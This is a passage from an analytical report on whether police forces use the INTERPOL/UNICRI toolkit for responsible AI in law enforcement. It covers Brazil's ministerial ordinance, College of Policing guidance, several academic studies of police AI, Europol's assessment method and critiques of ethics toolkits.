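The project is also smaller than "five countries" suggests, because the plan refers to five participating agencies, apparently one in each country. In India and Brazil, state forces do most of the policing, so even a successful pilot with one agency would not reach most officers. Language could be another obstacle if the project relies on T.R.A.I.L., because English is not an official language in Brazil, Kazakhstan or Oman.

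The two pilots on public trust will involve two of the five agencies, which UNICRI and INTERPOL have not named. They are meant to test ways of being open about police AI and building trust in it. In April 2026 UNICRI announced a report on this subject, *Decoding Transparency*, but its news list does not link the report to either pilot. One expected result is that the two agencies will better understand how to "dispel common myths and misconceptions about AI in law enforcement". People do have misconceptions about police AI, but some of their distrust is well founded, such as the fear of wrongful arrest after a false face match. A pilot could raise trust through better publicity without any change to the system or how the force uses it. It would be more convincing if the agency published what its systems do and how often they are wrong, and then made changes in response to what people said.

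Most of the other expected results are just as hard to check. UNICRI and INTERPOL expect leaders to gain capacity, agencies to gain "insights" into their weaknesses, and the public to become more aware, but the project description has no starting values or targets, some of which the readiness assessment could supply. If each of the five agencies completed it at the start and again two years later, with the same outsider present, the organisers could report how many had moved up a level on processes and which new procedures accounted for the change.

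## What police documents and independent research show about use

The organisers can record workshop attendance, but evidence of adoption or effect would have to come mostly from police forces, ministries and independent researchers. Four web searches (a general one in English, two on Brazil, and one on England and Wales) found one official police text that recommends part of the toolkit. It is national guidance for England and Wales, and forces do not have to follow the recommendation. The searches found no completed questionnaire and no case in which a force attributed a decision about an AI system to the toolkit.

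There were only four searches, and Brazil was the only AI-POL country they covered individually. They did not separately cover India, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Oman, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore or the United States, or any country's tenders, audits or parliamentary answers. They could have missed, for example, a Canadian force that had written the toolkit into its procurement rules.

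### Brazil's ordinance on police technology

Brazil, which hosted the first AI-POL workshop, has national rules on police AI in the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Portaria MJSP Nº 961, de 24 de junho de 2025* (2025), a justice ministry ordinance on technology for criminal investigation and intelligence. The ordinance binds the federal police bodies, as well as state and municipal forces when they buy technology with money from two federal funds.

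Under the ordinance, police use of AI must be proportionate, and officers must review any output that could harm someone's fundamental rights. Police may use AI for real-time biometric identification of people in public places only in five situations, such as searching for a missing person or carrying out an arrest warrant. For other uses of AI, a force must give a formal justification and first study the possible negative impacts.

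The toolkit's risk assessment would suit those studies well, but the ministry does not prescribe a method for them or mention the toolkit, INTERPOL or UNICRI in the ordinance. The ordinance is therefore not a case of adoption. It is also weak evidence about whether Brazilian police in general use the toolkit, because ordinances usually cite laws rather than handbooks, and the ministry issued this one two months before the workshop in Curitiba.

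The agencies' own documents would be more informative. The ministry gave them 90 days to revise their internal rules and contracts and submit compliance plans. A Brazilian agency that relied on the toolkit might have named it in those documents, although the deadline fell only about a month after the workshop.

### The recommendation in England and Wales

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has a guidance page for people who run police AI projects. The page, *Scoping, risk and commissioning*, suggests that forces consider scoring their risks and refers them to "the INTERPOL AI risk assessment", in which each risk gets a score for the level of harm and the likelihood. This is almost certainly the toolkit's risk questionnaire, since the description fits and INTERPOL has no other well-known AI risk assessment.

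This only just counts as adoption. The College of Policing, a national body, includes the questionnaire in its guidance on commissioning AI as something forces "could consider". *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025), the College's overview of that guidance, says the guidance introduces no new obligations. There is no sign yet that any force has followed the suggestion, so the page is not evidence that the questionnaire has been tried or has had an effect.

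The College of Policing also uses the scores differently from INTERPOL and UNICRI, which accept only low risks. It suggests that forces use scores to set their own thresholds for the risks they will accept, monitor, report, take outside advice on or avoid. If Northport, the invented force, were in England, it could decide that its score of 8 for wrongful arrest, a high risk under the toolkit, was acceptable with an outside audit. Letting forces set their own thresholds is more workable, but a force that badly wants a system could set its threshold at 8.

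Northport's project lead would also have a lot of domestic guidance to read before reaching INTERPOL's form. The College of Policing's overview names several companion documents, all British, including an AI strategy, a covenant and an AI Playbook from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's police chiefs, and a Responsible AI Checklist that the NPCC wrote with PROBabLE Futures, a university research project. The College explains elsewhere in the guidance that the ethical standards forces have to meet are in its own code of practice on data ethics, which incorporates the NPCC covenant.

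Other British documents follow the same pattern. Surrey Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which also covers Sussex, takes its definition of AI from principles that the NPCC endorsed. The Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* credits the NPCC's AI lead with the strategy and the playbook. In December 2025, the technology trade association techUK listed the frameworks behind responsible police AI as the covenant, the checklist, the playbook and forces' ethics committees. It included nothing from INTERPOL.

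techUK also noted that there are no national figures on how much AI the police have adopted. If nobody counts the systems, it is unlikely that anyone counts how many project teams have filled in an optional form.

The British trade press has also mentioned the toolkit. *Adopting ethical AI in policing*, published in Police Professional, says the toolkit has more detailed guidance on equality and non-discrimination.

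### A map of 58 AI tools

British forces have had many opportunities to use the toolkit. In *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) identified 58 AI tools that police, prisons and other bodies were using, trialling or experimenting with. They included only systems that learn from data, and drew on public sources and 16 interviews with nine police officers from seven forces, three people from regulators or oversight bodies, two lawyers and two people from industry.

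A third of the 58 tools were in use, and another 38% had reached the testing stage. Most were for the early stages of a case. Forty-four had a role in community policing and managing offenders, and 43 in investigation, but only one in court trials and none in sentencing. (A tool can belong to several stages.) Private companies had developed 57% of the tools, and police or other public bodies had built 22% in-house. Interest in using language models for tasks such as drafting witness statements was growing, but evaluations of these models were rare.

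Taka and colleagues mention neither the toolkit nor the NPCC's playbook. That omission is very weak evidence that police forces don't use them, because the researchers were not studying guidance. For each tool they recorded details such as its purpose, users, developer and stage of deployment, but not whether or how anyone had assessed its risks. They don't mention the NPCC's checklist either, although their mapping comes from PROBabLE Futures, the project that helped to write it. The mapping is also incomplete, because some people declined or ignored interview requests and many forces took no part.

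The researchers plan to put the map online and let outsiders propose changes. If the map also recorded which risk assessment each force had used, it would be the best available source on whether English and Welsh forces use the toolkit.

### Groups that disagreed about the same systems

The second study is more useful, although it isn't about the toolkit. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day of discussions between 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics. They worked in six groups, reshuffled at midday, and discussed 13 uses of AI with a focus on racial bias. Every group received the same short information sheet on each use. The groups then rated the use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable, and wrote down their reasons and any checks they wanted.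 They completed 76 worksheets, some without a rating.

The table shows how many groups gave each rating to seven of the uses.

| Use of AI | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
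| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Classifying and summarising incident reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Chatbot for the public | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Predicting reoffending was the only use that every group with a rating called unacceptable. Jorgensen and colleagues write that participants rejected three uses outright, which is too strong, because the other two only had an average rating above medium.

The disagreement matters for the toolkit because its scores also depend on who gives them. The groups that gave ratings agreed on only four of the 13 uses, and transcription received all three possible ratings. The group that rated transcription low risk considered data security, existing rules and training, while the group that rated it unacceptable worried that the software would misunderstand Black victims and witnesses. The toolkit's definitions of "moderate" and "severe" might narrow such gaps.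 A project team inside one force would probably agree more, but partly because none of its members would share the concern about Black victims and witnesses.

The participants were not typical of the police or the public. Most came through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme on racial disparities, and had already worked on the subject. The groups considered the uses in the same order, so tiredness or earlier discussions may have affected the later ratings.

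Jorgensen and colleagues cite the NPCC's playbook, covenant and checklist, but not the toolkit. They also describe Essex Police's decision in March 2026 to pause live facial recognition, which would count as an effect of the toolkit if the toolkit had prompted it. The force paused the system because a study it had commissioned found that it performed significantly differently for Black people. A questionnaire can prompt a force to test its own system in this way, but completing one does not replace the test.

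### Whether forces with other guidance need the toolkit

Perhaps British forces rarely cite the toolkit because they don't need it. They have their own guidance, and they can also use a European method that the UK helped to write. Europol's *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) is the work of a group with members from Australia, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the UK. It covers any new police technology, including AI, and has seven steps:

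1. Describe the moral problem, including people's first reactions to the technology.
2. Collect the relevant facts.
3. List the people affected and what they want or fear.
4. Choose the values that matter most, usually three to five. Europol suggests transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability.
5. Work out options that respect those values.
6. Test the options and justify a choice.
7. Write a short summary.

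In the sixth and most demanding step, the force asks whether it would always be appropriate to use the technology in similar conditions, whether the use serves the people concerned and does not treat them only as a means, whether the public would accept it if they knew about it, and whether the force has the skills and resources to take responsibility for it. If any answer is no, the force must change or reject the plan. It then estimates the short- and long-term consequences for each affected group and chooses the option with the best overall result.

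Northport could complete this method much faster than the toolkit, and would have a clearer rule for stopping than the toolkit's workbook gives. But the method has no scores or readiness assessment, and Europol assumes that the force has already settled whether the technology is legal. The test of consequences could also make facial recognition too easy to justify, if a modest benefit to many shopkeepers were judged to outweigh the wrongful arrest of one person. The four questions are meant to catch such cases first, but like the toolkit's, they depend on the force answering honestly.

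It is plausible that police in England and Wales rely on domestic guidance instead of the toolkit, since domestic documents come first there and INTERPOL's questionnaire appears only as an optional scoring method. Brazil's ordinance also fits this explanation, because the ministry wrote its own rules. Neither case proves it, because forces might ignore the toolkit even if they had no other guidance. Countries with little guidance of their own would provide a better test, since police there should cite the toolkit more often if the explanation is right. If they don't, it is more likely that few people know about the toolkit or that it takes too much work.

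### Secrecy, vendors and lack of staff

Some forces may be using the toolkit without publishing anything about it. UK police disclose little about their AI systems. The government has a standard form for public bodies to publish how they use algorithms, but as of 2025 police forces had published only two records, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. Forces do not have to use the form.

UNICRI's *Decoding Transparency* (2026), a study with BI Norwegian Business School, examines the reasons for this lack of openness. UNICRI held 48 interviews with 52 people across five world regions, including police, human rights specialists, communications experts and social scientists. Many questions concerned a hypothetical system that blurs people in camera footage and alerts an operator to unusual events. The researchers also reviewed the literature and drew on about a dozen experiments by the business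 school, which is publishing them separately.

The interviewees described a deeply rooted culture of secrecy. Police experts said forces usually released details only once a system was in place. Some secrecy is necessary, for example to protect an active investigation, but interviewees said forces often overuse this argument, and one police expert thought most police work could be made public without harm. Vendors may forbid a force to publish information about a product, or withhold technical details from the force itself. Many forces also lack staff who can explain AI to the public. UNICRI also identifies weak disclosure laws and fear of a public backlash as obstacles.

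UNICRI was asking about openness, so it is an inference that the same obstacles affect the toolkit's use. Vendor restrictions are probably the most serious. Northport cannot rate the risk of false matches if the company won't reveal error rates for different groups, and more than half of the tools that Taka and colleagues found came from private companies. Lack of staff is nearly as important, because a small force would need a lot of time to complete both questionnaires. In a secretive culture, managers might avoid recording a low score or a high risk because a journalist could later request the document.

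Operational confidentiality, by contrast, mainly stops outsiders from seeing the completed forms. It shouldn't stop a force from completing them internally, so the toolkit could look less used than it is.

The study was also a missed opportunity to learn whether police had used the toolkit. UNICRI's published list of topics for the police interviews includes experience with AI systems and with informing the public, but not use of the toolkit.

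### The criticism of ethics toolkits

Filling in every form might not change a force's decisions. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), by Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill, sets out a well-known version of this concern. The paper examines 27 AI ethics toolkits that predate INTERPOL and UNICRI's, and finds that the help they gave did not match the ethical work they called for. They had little advice on power within organisations, such as what an employee should do when a manager wants to launch a product despite ethical concerns.

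INTERPOL and UNICRI's toolkit is better than that in some respects, since the roadmap covers oversight and a manager has to sign the decision. But the force still assesses itself. If Northport's chief has already promised the software to local shopkeepers, a form alone will not give enough support to the analyst who scores wrongful arrest as a high risk.

Jorgensen and colleagues make a related criticism of checklists and impact assessments for police AI. They argue that these treat ethics as a separate line of enquiry, when it should help decide whether a use is worth pursuing at all. Their participants, who had no checklist of principles, kept asking whether a tool worked, whether it would bring a real benefit, and whether everyone would share in that benefit. The criticism is only partly fair to the toolkit, because its workbook covers alternatives to AI. It applies more strongly to the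 question of who takes part, because communities have no role in the risk questionnaire.

No group in the workshop used a toolkit, so the workshop did not test toolkits. A test would give some project teams INTERPOL and UNICRI's questionnaire and others only a general discussion, then compare the harms each set of teams noticed and the decisions they made.

The closest thing to a reply to these critics is *UNICRI* (2025), an interview that Odhran McCarthy, a UNICRI programme officer, gave to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. He was not responding to them, but he made more modest claims for the toolkit than they assume. He thought the toolkit's most valuable part was the introductory material, which explains AI, human rights and ethics in terms that police understand. He said the "first crucial step" was an early and honest self-assessment involving the legal, personnel and ethics departments.

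This is a reasonable defence of the toolkit as teaching material, because a force that has never bought an AI system would learn a lot from the Introduction even if it never scored a risk. It is a weaker defence of the questionnaires, which are supposed to inform real decisions. More than two years after the launch, McCarthy also described implementing the toolkit with agencies as the next stage of UNICRI's work.
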